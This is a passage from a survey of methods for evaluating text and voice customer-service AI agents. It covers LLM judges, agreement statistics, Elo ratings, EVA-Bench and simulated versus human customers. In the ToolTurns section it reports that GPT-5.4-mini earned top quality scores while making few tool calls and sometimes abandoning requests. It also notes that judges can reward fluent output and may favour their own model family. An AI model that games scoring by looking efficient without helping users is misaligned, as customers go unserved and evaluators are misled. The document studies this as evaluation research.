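Each quality has only five possible scores, so a difference of 0.01 in its average is equivalent to scoring about 4% of conversations one step higher or lower. Gholami and colleagues therefore do not interpret small gaps in the second decimal place. GPT-5.4-mini's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 in total score, 0.817 to 0.809, is such a gap.

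The weights also let an agent score well without helping the customer. A conversation that gets 0 for correctness and full marks for everything else still scores 0.70. A second LLM judge separately assessed whether the agent had resolved each request, and its results often differed greatly from the quality scores.

| Agent | Quality total | Requests resolved | All three resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
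| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.817 | 56.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.809 | 69.6% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.685 | 67.9% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.646 | 57.0% | 25.1% |

Across the nine agents, the rank correlation between quality and resolved requests was only 0.23, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls, 3.6 per conversation, and sometimes gave up on a request. An agent that does little but writes fluently about it can look consistent and efficient. On one problem, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.925 for quality but failed all three requests.

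The judge rating task success sees only the tool results from the current request, so it may mark down an agent that correctly reuses something it looked up earlier. All nine agents did worse on the follow-ups than on the opening request, and Gholami and colleagues don't know how much of the drop comes from this limitation.

### Single replies and whole conversations

A score for a whole conversation can hide a mistake in the middle. *TD-Eval* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that recommends a restaurant after the database search has found none. The agent recovers later, and automatic checks of the whole conversation give it full marks. In a τ-bench conversation, an agent said a shop had 12 kinds of T-shirt when it had 10, and still passed the check for required text.

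Their method therefore has GPT-4o score every reply. GPT-4o receives the conversation so far, the database results, the agent's reply and a set of policy rules, and rates the reply from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) on how well it fits the conversation, how accurately it uses the database and how closely it follows policy. These scores show where a conversation went wrong, but averaging them over turns can hide the mistake again, since nine replies rated 5 and one rated 1 average 4.6.

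Such averages are also hard to compare between agents. GPT-4o's replies averaged 4.20 across the three qualities and GPT-4o-mini's 4.05, and nothing in the scale tells a company whether customers would notice. Acikgoz and colleagues therefore add a comparison of whole conversations. The judge sees two agents' conversations for the same goal and picks the better one or calls them equal. The results go into Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every agent starts at 1000 and gains points for winning, with more for beating a stronger opponent. In the standard formula, the expected result for agent X against agent Y is

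expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of Y − rating of X) / 400))

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a final leaderboard score of 1280 and GPT-4o had 1107, so the formula predicts that Claude would win about 73% of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

A judge often finds it easier to choose the better of two conversations than to decide whether one deserves a 4, and pairwise choices can separate agents whose average ratings are nearly equal. But Elo ratings computed from these choices are only relative, so the best of seven bad agents would finish at the top, and a company can't tell from its rating whether the agent is fit for customers. The ratings also still depend on the judge's taste.

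The middle of the ranking is also uncertain because the article gives two conflicting sets of results. The leaderboard, based on 1,488 comparisons per model, puts Mistral Large fourth, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The accompanying text puts it second and gives Claude a rating of 1514 after 600 comparisons. Both versions put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and GPT-3.5 Turbo last.

To compare the judge's ratings with people's, Acikgoz and colleagues recruited ten graduate-level computer scientists from their own networks. All ten rated the same five conversations, and nearly 90% of their ratings were 4 or 5, so they mostly used only two points of the five-point scale. The written instructions may have caused some confusion because they defined 1 as the worst score but then numbered the descriptions from 1, starting with "Very Good".

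Cohen's kappa tends to be low for such lopsided ratings, so the researchers used two alternatives. Randolph's kappa fixes chance agreement at one divided by the number of options, or 0.20 on a five-point scale. In Gwet's AC1, estimated chance agreement shrinks as ratings cluster on a few points.

Nine of the annotators then rated 90 more conversations. For single replies, Randolph's kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators was 0.50, so they chose the same score about 60% of the time (0.20 + 0.50 × 0.80). The annotators had agreed with one another only slightly more often, with a kappa of 0.54. For comparison, if nine in ten human ratings were again 4 or 5, a judge choosing at random between those two scores would match about 45% of them. For whole conversations, the kappa was 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.34 for the benchmarks' own automatic checks. The lower figure doesn't show that the automatic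 checks are worse measures of task success, because readers can approve of a conversation like agent A's.

### Quadratic-weighted kappa

Neither of these statistics, as used here, considers how far apart two ratings are. Quadratic-weighted kappa does. It gives each disagreement a penalty equal to the square of the distance between the two ratings:

κ_w = 1 − (total observed penalty) / (total penalty expected by chance)

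penalty for ratings *i* and *j* = (*i* − *j*)² / (*K* − 1)²

*K* is the number of points on the scale. On a three-point scale, the penalty is 0.25 for a one-point disagreement and 1 for a two-point disagreement.

| | Reader 2: 1 | Reader 2: 2 | Reader 2: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1: 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Reader 1: 2 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 20 |
| Reader 1: 3 | 0 | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

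The two raters agree on 34 of the 50 conversations and differ by one point on the other 16, so the observed penalty is 16 × 0.25 = 4. The number of conversations expected by chance in each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 50. Chance would produce 24 disagreements of one point (4 + 4 + 8 + 8) and 8 of two points (4 + 4), for a penalty of 24 × 0.25 + 8 × 1 = 14. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 4/14, or about 0.71. Ordinary kappa for the same table is only 0.50.

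Suppose the readers still agree on 34 conversations and the totals stay the same, but four of the 16 disagreements are between a 1 and a 3. The observed penalty rises to 12 × 0.25 + 4 × 1 = 7 and weighted kappa falls to 0.50, while ordinary kappa doesn't change. Using these weights again assumes that the points on the scale are evenly spaced, so a weighted kappa of 0.71 isn't directly comparable with an unweighted one.

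In ToolTurns, the LLM judge and human annotators had a weighted kappa of 0.53 for the five quality scores and a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 for whether the agent resolved the request. They agreed less on the quality scores even though weighting usually raises kappa.

### EVA-Bench: accuracy and experience in spoken conversations

Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) apply several of these methods to voice agents in *EVA-Bench*. They work at ServiceNow, which sells help-desk software to companies. Their 213 scenarios cover airline customer service, human resources in healthcare and IT support, and each includes the correct final state of the database. A simulated caller with a synthesized voice talks to the agent, following a decision tree that determines what to choose when the agent offers alternatives.

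An LLM judge checks whether the simulated caller followed its instructions, and an audio judge checks whether it spoke names and codes clearly. If either check fails, the program reruns the conversation. This happened in 12% of runs across four systems, mostly because the caller hung up too early or departed from the decision tree. Seven people also reviewed 50 airline conversations and found that the caller was realistic and stuck to its goal in all of them.

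The agent gets one result for accuracy and one for experience, and each has three parts.

| Result | Part | What it covers | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Task completion | End-state check | Exact match |
| Accuracy | Faithfulness | Invented facts, misreported tool results, broken policies, guesses where the agent should have asked | 2 on a 1–3 scale |
| Accuracy | Speech fidelity | Whether the voice says codes, dates and amounts correctly | 95% of turns |
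| Experience | Turn-taking | Pauses and interruptions | 0.8 out of 1 |
| Experience | Conversation progression | Repetition, forgotten information, needless tool calls, poor questions | 2 on a 1–3 scale |
| Experience | Conciseness | Whether a listener can take in each reply at once | Average of 2 on a 1–3 scale |

A conversation must pass all three parts to pass for accuracy or experience, so politeness can't make up for a wrong fee. The scales describe specific faults. For faithfulness, the judge rates five kinds of fault separately, and the lowest rating becomes the score. A 1 means a violation that matters to the customer, such as making an irreversible change without the required confirmation, and a 2 means a minor or doubtful one.

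The pass mark has a large effect on the pass rate. Across all systems, 56% of conversations passed for faithfulness, but only 24% got a 3. For conversation progression, the figures were 81% and 39%. Bogavelli and colleagues chose the lower mark because requiring a perfect score from current voice agents would lower all the scores and hide differences between the agents.

#### Do the judges agree with people?

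Two linguists rated 63 conversations for each of the four qualities that a model judges. The table gives kappa between the model and the linguists, and between the two linguists. Speech fidelity is a yes-or-no rating, so its two pairs of figures are the same.

| Quality | Full scale: judge and linguists | Full scale: two linguists | Pass or fail: judge and linguists | Pass or fail: two linguists |
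|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Conversation progression | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Conciseness | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Speech fidelity | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

A judge can agree with the linguists more than they agree with each other, partly because its rating often matches one of theirs when they disagree, which earns it partial credit. Another reason is that, for the three text qualities, the linguists saw the ratings and explanations of three candidate judges while they worked, without knowing which model had written which. Bogavelli and colleagues did this because people struggled to find subtle faults in long transcripts without help. The linguists checked the judges' reasoning against the transcript, but reading that reasoning first may still have moved their ratings closer to the judges'. For speech fidelity, they only listened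 to the recording and read the intended text, so 0.78 is the clearest evidence that a judge can match people.

Two trained linguists scoring conversation progression reached a weighted kappa of 0.77 on the full scale, but a kappa of only 0.55 on pass or fail. Weighted kappa penalizes only lightly a disagreement between a 1 and a 2, which is the line between failing and passing. Failures were also fairly rare, which tends to lower kappa. If the linguists often can't agree on whether a conversation stalled badly enough to fail, small differences between systems on this score mean little.

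#### Results

Twelve systems went through every scenario five times. Seven were cascades, in which one model transcribes the caller's speech, an LLM writes a reply and a third model reads it aloud. Three were speech-to-speech models, which take in audio and produce audio directly. The other two were hybrids, which take in audio but use a separate model to speak. The table shows the share of conversations that passed and the average turn-taking score for five of the systems.

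| System | Type | Accuracy | Experience | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Speech-to-speech | 0.47 | 0.57 | about 0.82 |
| Nova-3, GPT-5.4 and Sonic 3 | Cascade | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Scribe, Gemini 3 Flash and Conversational v3 | Cascade | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Whisper, Qwen3.5-27B and Voxtral | Cascade | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Hybrid | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

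No system passed more than half of its conversations on both accuracy and experience, and only GPT-Realtime-1.5 exceeded 0.4 on both. Systems were also inconsistent when scenarios were repeated, with a median accuracy gap of 0.44 between passing at least one of five runs and passing all five. This gap is probably an underestimate because the researchers raised each pass rate to the fifth power.

Many of the cascades' errors began with a misheard name or code. Across the seven cascades, accuracy in transcribing names and codes had a correlation of 0.93 with task completion. The LLM also mattered. Of two cascades with the same transcription model, the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of tasks and the one with GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%. The judge found policy violations in a larger share of conversations with speech-to-speech models than with cascades, by about 25 percentage points on average,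 but the cascades' conversations broke down more often, which gave the cascades fewer chances to break a rule.

In a smaller test with 90 scenarios, the caller had a French accent, coffee-shop noise in the background, or both. With both, task completion fell by 19 percentage points on average for the cascades and changed by no more than 5 points for the speech-to-speech models. The test used only one accent and one kind of noise, and the accented caller also had a different voice, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the accent itself.

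### Why timing dominated the experience score

Almost all the variation in experience scores came from turn-taking. Fewer than 1% of conversations failed on conciseness and about 19% failed on conversation progression, so neither did much to separate the systems. On turn-taking, the three speech-to-speech models averaged 0.82 to 0.83, and the next best system averaged 0.58. Because a conversation must pass all three parts, a system with slow replies fails on experience whatever it says.

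A program calculates this score from timestamps. If nobody interrupts, a reply gets full marks when it starts 0.5 to 2 seconds after the caller stops speaking. The score then falls linearly to 0 at 3.5 seconds. If the agent uses a tool, the limits are 3 and 5 seconds, so a reply after 4 seconds gets 0.5. An agent that interrupts the caller gets at most 0.5 for that turn. If the caller interrupts the agent, the agent loses more marks the longer it keeps talking.

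The three cascades with the highest accuracy took more than 5 seconds on average to reply when they used a tool. The two with the best experience scores took less than 2.7 seconds, but were much less accurate. Stronger LLMs seem to need more time than a phone call allows, which fits the gap between typed and spoken agents in τ-Voice. Part of the delay may be avoidable, because Bogavelli and colleagues used default settings and none of the common techniques for reducing it, such as having the agent say something before it looks up an order.

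The ranking doesn't depend much on the pass mark. Bogavelli and colleagues tried marks from 0.5 to 0.95, and 61 of the 66 pairs of systems kept the same order. The turn-taking scoring curve is more debatable. In human conversation, the gap between speakers is typically about 0.2 seconds. The researchers set more generous limits because no voice agent they tested comes close to that. But their curve rises from 0, for a reply that starts half a second before the caller finishes, to 1 at half a second after. A gap of 0.2 seconds therefore scores only 0.7, and an agent that always replied with ordinary human timing would fail. A high turn-taking score means that the timing is acceptable for a current voice agent, not that it is natural.

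A reader of the transcript would miss the delays. The cascade with GPT-5.4 scored 0.74 for conversation progression, above the 0.64 of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a speech-to-speech model, and was much more faithful to its instructions. By these scores it is the better agent, but over the phone its caller sits through long silences and may wonder whether the line has gone dead. Ratings of naturalness in speech therefore need recordings or timestamps as well as words. How much customers mind the wait is a separate question. In the study by Gan and colleagues, the voice assistant with the highest satisfaction also drew the most complaints about delay.

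### Biases of LLM judges

Even a judge that agrees well with people can consistently favor certain kinds of writing. A tester can check for this by changing a reply's style but not its content. If adding thanks and apologies to agent B's messages raised its score for following policy, the judge would be rewarding politeness. To check whether the judge favors length, the tester can pad a reply with sentences that add no information.

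The evidence on length is mixed. Bogavelli and colleagues try to keep long replies from earning extra credit by scoring conciseness separately, with a list of faults such as reading out every option. However, their judge gave such high marks for conciseness that this part of the experience score hardly affected any result. In ToolTurns, the efficiency score rewards brevity so strongly that an agent can gain by doing too little. The number of turns may also matter. As a simulated customer in clem:todd, the tiny model Llama-3.2-1B scored 3.84 for naturalness, above three larger models that scored 2.42 to 2.82, possibly because short or aborted conversations leave little room for repetition.

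The evidence on politeness is weaker. GPT-5.4-mini's high quality scores in ToolTurns suggest that smooth, concise answers can get high ratings from a judge even when they don't help the user, but the scores don't show whether this is due to politeness, fluency or the weight given to efficiency.

Bogavelli and colleagues warn that a judge may also favour writing like its own, particularly when the judge and the agent come from the same model family, as some of theirs do. In ToolTurns the judge, GPT-OSS, was also one of the nine agents. It came sixth for quality and last for resolved requests, partly because it often answered without formally closing the request. Any favouritism was too weak to lift it from last place for resolved requests, and only a second judge could show whether there was any.

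Chalamalasetti and colleagues used a second judge, Llama-3.3-70B, to rate their simulated customers. It rated itself lower than GPT-4o had (4.28 against 4.42) and its main rival, Qwen2.5-32B, higher (4.87 against 4.65). Among the smaller models, it rated all three Llama models higher than GPT-4o had, one of them at 3.25 instead of 2.42, and the Qwen model lower (2.55 against 2.75). These results don't clearly show that the Llama judge favors its own family, but changing the judge moved one score by 0.83 on a five-point scale.

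Scores in TD-Eval depended less on the choice of judge. Acikgoz and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rate the same three agents. All three judges gave similar scores and ranked the agents in the same order, although Llama sometimes gave higher scores. GPT-4o's scores also barely changed when it rated the same replies five times. Repeated ratings can only reveal randomness, however, because a judge biased towards long answers would favour them every time.

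Another remedy is to narrow the judge's task. In TurnFlow the LLM only picks out evidence from the final answer, such as whether it rejects the timeline, and a program applies the pass rules. When Chen and colleagues tried different LLMs for this step, any two versions gave the same verdict in 92% to 96% of cases. Each version agreed with human judgments in 88% to 90% of the cases people checked. This method leaves the judge less room to reward style, but it works only when the tester can list in advance what a good answer must and must not contain.

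Testers can also choose a different model to judge each quality. Bogavelli and colleagues compared candidates on sets of 100 to 147 labelled examples. Claude Opus 4.6 rated faithfulness correctly 84% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 was better at judging conversation progression, 79% to 74%. The labels came partly from the candidates themselves. When Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same rating, that rating became the label, and a person labelled only the examples where they differed. These examples can therefore reveal a fault in one model but not a bias that all three share, so the later check against linguists is important.

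## Ratings by people who played the customer

The linguists, annotators and LLM judges in the last section scored conversations they hadn't taken part in. A person who took part knows how tiresome it was to give the same order number three times. But customers can't see the company's database and have seldom read its policy, so they can miss errors that a program detects. Two studies published in 2026 replaced τ-bench's simulated user with people and kept its end-state check, so the same program scored conversations with people and with simulated users.

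### 451 people in the simulated user's place

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults living in the United States and divided them into three groups. Each group worked through all 165 airline and shop scenarios, which produced 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Participants read the scenario in a side panel, chatted with the agent in the main window and typed a stop command when they thought the matter was finished.

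Paid participants can be careless, so GPT-5 scored each session from 0 to 100 on how well the participant played the customer and completed the survey, and the researchers kept only sessions that scored at least 80. One researcher tested this filter by independently labelling 51 sessions. GPT-5 accepted 36 of them, of which 34 were good, and rejected 6 of the 40 good sessions. A language model may be most likely to reject participants who behave least like the customers it would generate, which would make the remaining participants look slightly more like simulated users than people really are.

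After each conversation, participants chose one of the five answers about task success, gave the agent an overall score from 1 to 5 and rated six qualities.

| Quality | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Very inefficient, somewhat inefficient, about right, very efficient |
| Number of clarifying questions | Too few, about right, too many |
| Effort of answering them | Low, medium, high |
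| Human-likeness (compared with a human service worker) | No, partially, yes |
| Flow | Not smooth, OK, smooth, excellent |
| Willingness to use the agent again | Five answers from "absolutely no" to "absolutely yes" |

The average rating for clarifying questions can be misleading because the best answer is in the middle of the scale. If half the participants choose "too few" and half choose "too many", the average is "about right".

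### Simulated customers are easier to serve

The agent passed the end-state check in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Zhou and colleagues also tried 31 language models as the simulated user, with the same agent and scenarios. The agent did better with most of the general-purpose models than with people, with success rates as high as 77.8%. It did worse with four smaller models trained to imitate users or characters, but the researchers attributed this to the models' trouble following a complicated role.

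Part of the explanation is how simulated users write. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the 31 models.

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite word such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing doubt | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Proposing a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one scenario, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postal code, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". When it asked which order, the participant typed "I am not sure". The participant took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote complete sentences, gave its name and postal code, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In an airline scenario, the agent opened the wrong booking. The participant answered "Wrong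 reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologized for not knowing the right number and told the agent to add three bags to one of the bookings. An agent that needs full details and a forgiving customer will do well in tests where GPT-4o plays the customer.

To compare all 31 models, the researchers turned each habit into a similarity score:

similarity = 2 × (smaller of the two rates) / (model's rate + people's rate) × 100

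GPT-4o's politeness gets 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. The User-Sim Index is the mean of six scores. Four are averages of scores like this one, covering style, how the customer gives information, how the customer handles unclear points, and reactions to errors. The fifth reflects how closely the model's survey answers match people's, and the sixth how closely the agent's success rates with simulated customers match its success rates with people. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest, at 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Stronger models were not reliably better at playing customers. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

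A model scores well on the index if it matches people's average behaviour. A simulated user that was polite in 15.3% of its turns in every conversation would get full marks for politeness, although real customers range from effusive to rude. The counts also rely on word lists, and a customer who writes "instead" is not always changing approach.

Instructing a model to behave more like a person did not help much. On 50 scenarios, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. Its polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's rate of 11% on those scenarios. But its expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's rate of 6%, and it showed no more frustration than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

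### Customers also differ from one another

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied whether a simulated user represents some customers better than others. Their agent was GPT-4o. They first ran each shop scenario five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, grouped the scenarios by number of passes, from zero to five, and picked three from each of the six groups.

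The researchers then recruited about 40 people for each of nine groups. Six groups were American, with three age bands each for speakers of Standard American English and speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect associated with Black Americans. The other three were adults under 35 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Only 22 people joined the oldest AAVE group. Each person played four of the 18 scenarios, two from the harder half and two from the easier half. The researchers removed names and personality traits from the instructions so that participants would act as themselves.

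Before any person took part, the agent's pass rate already depended on which model simulated the customer. Across all 115 shop scenarios, the same agent passed 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The spread of nearly 9 points is as large as many differences between competing agents. Seshadri and colleagues note that Sonnet 4.5 may be a more capable customer or that the scenarios may have been in its training data, and that they can't tell which from their data.

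With American participants, the agent passed 45.2% of conversations on the 18 scenarios. The rate depended heavily on the group.

| Age | Standard American English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The 11-point gap remained in a statistical model that adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and scenario difficulty. In that model, Standard American English speakers had about 1.8 times the odds of success. The younger adults in India (46.2%), Kenya (43.5%) and Nigeria (43.7%) fell between the two American groups of the same age, and the differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

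The cause of the dialect gap is less certain than its size. The agent chose the right action but filled in a wrong detail, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% with Standard American English speakers. The agent may have misread the messages, or the participants may have given it different details, and the end-state check scores both cases as 0. Participants also classified their own everyday English, and some may write to a shop in a dialect closer to the standard. Messages from the two groups were nearly equal in length and politeness. The gap still matters to a company that serves both groups, because tests with the simulated user would not have revealed it.

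Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and decided who was responsible for each failure.

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

When people played the customer, they caused most of the failures themselves, so the lower success rate with people may not simply show how agents cope with real customers. A participant who skims the instructions and forgets to exchange the thermostat fails the scenario, whereas a real customer who forgets presumably didn't want the exchange very much or will write again later. Real customers do misstate order numbers and misunderstand questions, so some of these failures would also happen in a live service, but role-play alone can't show how many.

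### Calibration error

Overall success rates can hide how badly a simulated user predicts results with people. Both studies therefore use a calibration error, which compares success rates separately for scenarios of similar difficulty:

calibration error = sum over difficulty levels of (share of conversations at that level) × |success rate with simulated users − success rate with people|

Suppose a test has three levels.

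| Level | Share of conversations | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.25 | 10% | 30% | 20 | 5 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 60% | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| Easy | 0.25 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

The simulated user has a calibration error of 10 points, even though the overall success rate is 55% with both human and simulated customers. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the overall rate but not in the calibration error.

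The researchers picked the 18 scenarios equally from every level of simulated success, so the simulated success rate was exactly 50%. Standard American English speakers reached 50.6%, but their calibration error was still 11.7 points. It was 20.3 for AAVE speakers and 15.1 for all American participants. On the scenarios that the agent had never passed with the simulated user, it passed 30.8% of the time with American participants. On those it had passed three times out of five, it passed only 39.0% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make agents look too weak on the hardest scenarios and too strong on moderately difficult ones.

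Some of that pattern would appear even if the simulated user behaved exactly like a person. The researchers used the same five runs to sort the scenarios by difficulty and to calculate the simulated success rates. An agent that passes a scenario 30% of the time has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing all five runs. The scenario is then placed in the hardest level with a simulated rate of 0%, so people's success rate on it looks surprisingly high. Running new simulations after the sorting would have removed this effect.

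Random variation also raises calibration error, because gaps in either direction count as positive. Forty people playing four scenarios each produce 160 conversations, or about 27 per level, and a success rate based on 27 conversations is typically off by 7 or 8 points. The 13.0-point error for the youngest Standard American English speakers could therefore be about half noise.

Zhou and colleagues measured this floor directly by comparing their groups of participants with one another. They sorted scenarios into five levels by the agent's average success across all the simulated users, so their figures are not directly comparable with the ones above. The groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points. Among the simulated users, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had an error of 8.1 points, GPT-4o 9.6, GPT-5.1 17.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 33.9. By this measure, some simulated users predicted the agent's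 results with people about as well as another group of people did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a User-Sim Index of only 60.3, so a model can produce realistic success rates without sounding like a customer.

The difficulty levels are unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulated user to limit its polite phrases, 11 of the 18 scenarios moved to a different level. They take this as a sign that simulation is sensitive to its instructions. But if the agent passes a scenario half the time, two sets of five runs will have the same number of passes only about a quarter of the time, so rerunning the scenarios could have moved many of them even without the new instruction. Limiting polite phrases brought the simulated results closer to those of AAVE, Indian and Kenyan participants and further from those of Standard American English speakers and Nigerians.

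### What participants thought of the agent

Zhou and colleagues had language models answer the same survey about the same conversations, and looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than participants did, on a three-answer question where the largest possible difference was 2 points. It rated willingness to use the agent again, a question with five answers, 0.83 points higher than participants did, and task success 0.15 points lower.

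The first two gaps are large, but the third, at 0.15, is too small to show much. The five answers about success also don't form a natural scale. An agent that refuses a request and clearly explains why can have done its job perfectly, while "partially" may mean the agent got half the job wrong. The average therefore depends on where a researcher places the refusal on the scale.

The study's design may also have lowered the participants' ratings of human-likeness. The chat window showed the agent's intermediate reasoning and tool calls, which a shop would normally hide, and some participants said that seeing them made the agent's replies seem long-winded. Even so, if GPT-5.1 rates an agent as natural when the person chatting with it found it robotic, a company can't use GPT-5.1's ratings to predict how customers will feel.

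### Satisfied customers and failed checks

Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the end-state check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. With 495 conversations and a pass rate of 63.6%, that comes to about 127 and 104 conversations respectively. Participants' judgments therefore differed from the check's result in nearly half the conversations, close to the 50% expected if they had tossed coins. Ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and the other qualities were also nearly the same for passed and failed conversations.

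Zhou and colleagues conclude that the automatic check misses what customers care about. Their results support that, but don't show that the participants judged success correctly. Ines, after all, was delighted with a refund that agent A was forbidden to give. A participant might also trust a confident message and miss that the agent had exchanged the wrong lamp.

The check can also be wrong, because this version of τ-bench has known errors in its scenarios. A participant who overlooks part of the instructions may get everything they asked for and report success, even though the conversation fails the check. This fits the high share of failures that Seshadri and colleagues attributed to the customer.

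In some of the conversations that passed, the agent had correctly refused the participant's request. The survey offered an answer for this case, and 81% of the conversations in which participants chose it passed the check. If the 33% includes those participants, part of the disagreement is only apparent. Settling the remaining cases would require reading each disputed conversation alongside the scenario, the policy and the final database.

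Satisfaction ratings also fail to track task success when people only read the conversation. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, gave 150 τ²-bench conversations with simulated users to three readers who did not know the outcomes. The readers rated 40 of them at least 5 out of 7 for satisfaction, and 23 of those 40 (57.5%) had failed the check. The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so a high rating did not help predict the outcome. The researchers had deliberately weakened some of the agents in the sample. One was cut off after six steps and never completed a scenario, yet its average satisfaction rating was 4.6 because each message before the cut-off was helpful.

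A rater's accuracy depends heavily on what the rater can see. Bodhwani and colleagues had an LLM judge score about 3,700 other conversations, of which 40.2% had failed. When the judge saw the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls and was told to consider policy, 20.0% of the conversations it approved had failed. For a judge that saw only the chat and imagined itself as the shopper, the figure was 32.7%. The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study knew the goal but could not see the answer key or the final database, so a well-informed judge may be better than they were at telling whether the agent did its job.

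### Judges, readers and participants on the same conversations

In EVA-Bench, LLM judges agreed with linguists about as well as the linguists agreed with each other. The readers in Bodhwani and colleagues' study had rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.83 with two LLM judges, compared with 0.85 among themselves. These results seem hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's generous ratings in Zhou and colleagues' study.

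Part of the contradiction comes from the statistics. A judge that rates every conversation exactly one point higher than people do has a perfect rank correlation with them, but would do badly in a comparison of average scores. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used an AI system for help with mathematics or writing and then rated it from 1 to 10. GPT-4o's ratings of the interaction correlated with the participants' at 0.83 in mathematics and 0.89 in writing. The researchers first corrected for how harsh each participant was and averaged the ratings within 27 groups, which removes most of the disagreement about single conversations.

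Among 34 pairs of people who had worked on the same problem with the same mathematics tutor, 85.3% gave different ratings and 55.9% differed by more than one point. In 35.3% of the pairs, only one person reached the right answer. An LLM judge can therefore be useful for ranking agents by their average rating and still predict an individual customer's rating poorly.

Participants and readers also pay attention to different things. In *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017), people worked with a program on a shared task, and both they and outside readers rated the human-likeness of the same conversations. Participants tended to judge whether the program cooperated and had a sensible strategy, and one complained of being ignored after answering twice. Readers relied more on length, spelling and formality. An LLM judge has the same transcript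 as the readers, so it can easily pick up the same features.

*Substance over Style* (2025) provides one of the clearest comparisons of participant, expert and LLM ratings, because all three kinds of rater scored the same conversations. Each of 31 people talked to five AI coaches and rated the conversations. Three professional coaches and Gemini 2.0 Flash then answered the same questions about the 155 transcripts. The table gives intraclass correlations, for which 1 means identical ratings and values near 0 mean no agreement.

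| Questions about | Experts and participants | LLM and participants | Experts and LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Bond between coach and client | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Motivation | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| Goal setting | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The experts' ratings were closer to the participants' than the LLM's were, except on motivation. The comparison favored the experts, because the researchers averaged the three experts' ratings, which smooths out individual quirks, but used a single rating from the LLM. The LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is also an old model by now. Still, it matched neither group well here, so LLM judges do not automatically agree with readers. It came closest on goal setting, where the questions were the most factual.

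Agreement also depended on the measure for voice agents. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), LLM judges and human annotators gave almost the same scores for turn efficiency in telephone company conversations. But the judges' scores for user experience were about twice as high as the annotators', and the annotators recorded more than three times as many safety problems as the judges. EVA-Bench probably got better agreement because its scales list specific faults and its linguists had mostly seen the judges' reasoning.

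Agreement between two outsiders may also mean little if both are guessing. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators compared 175 pairs of conversations and, without the user's own opinion, judged which one the user would have found more satisfying. They agreed with LLM judges in 59.0% of ratings (kappa 0.34) and with one another in only 47.4% (kappa 0.19), partly because people declared 22% of pairs a tie and the judges hardly ever did.

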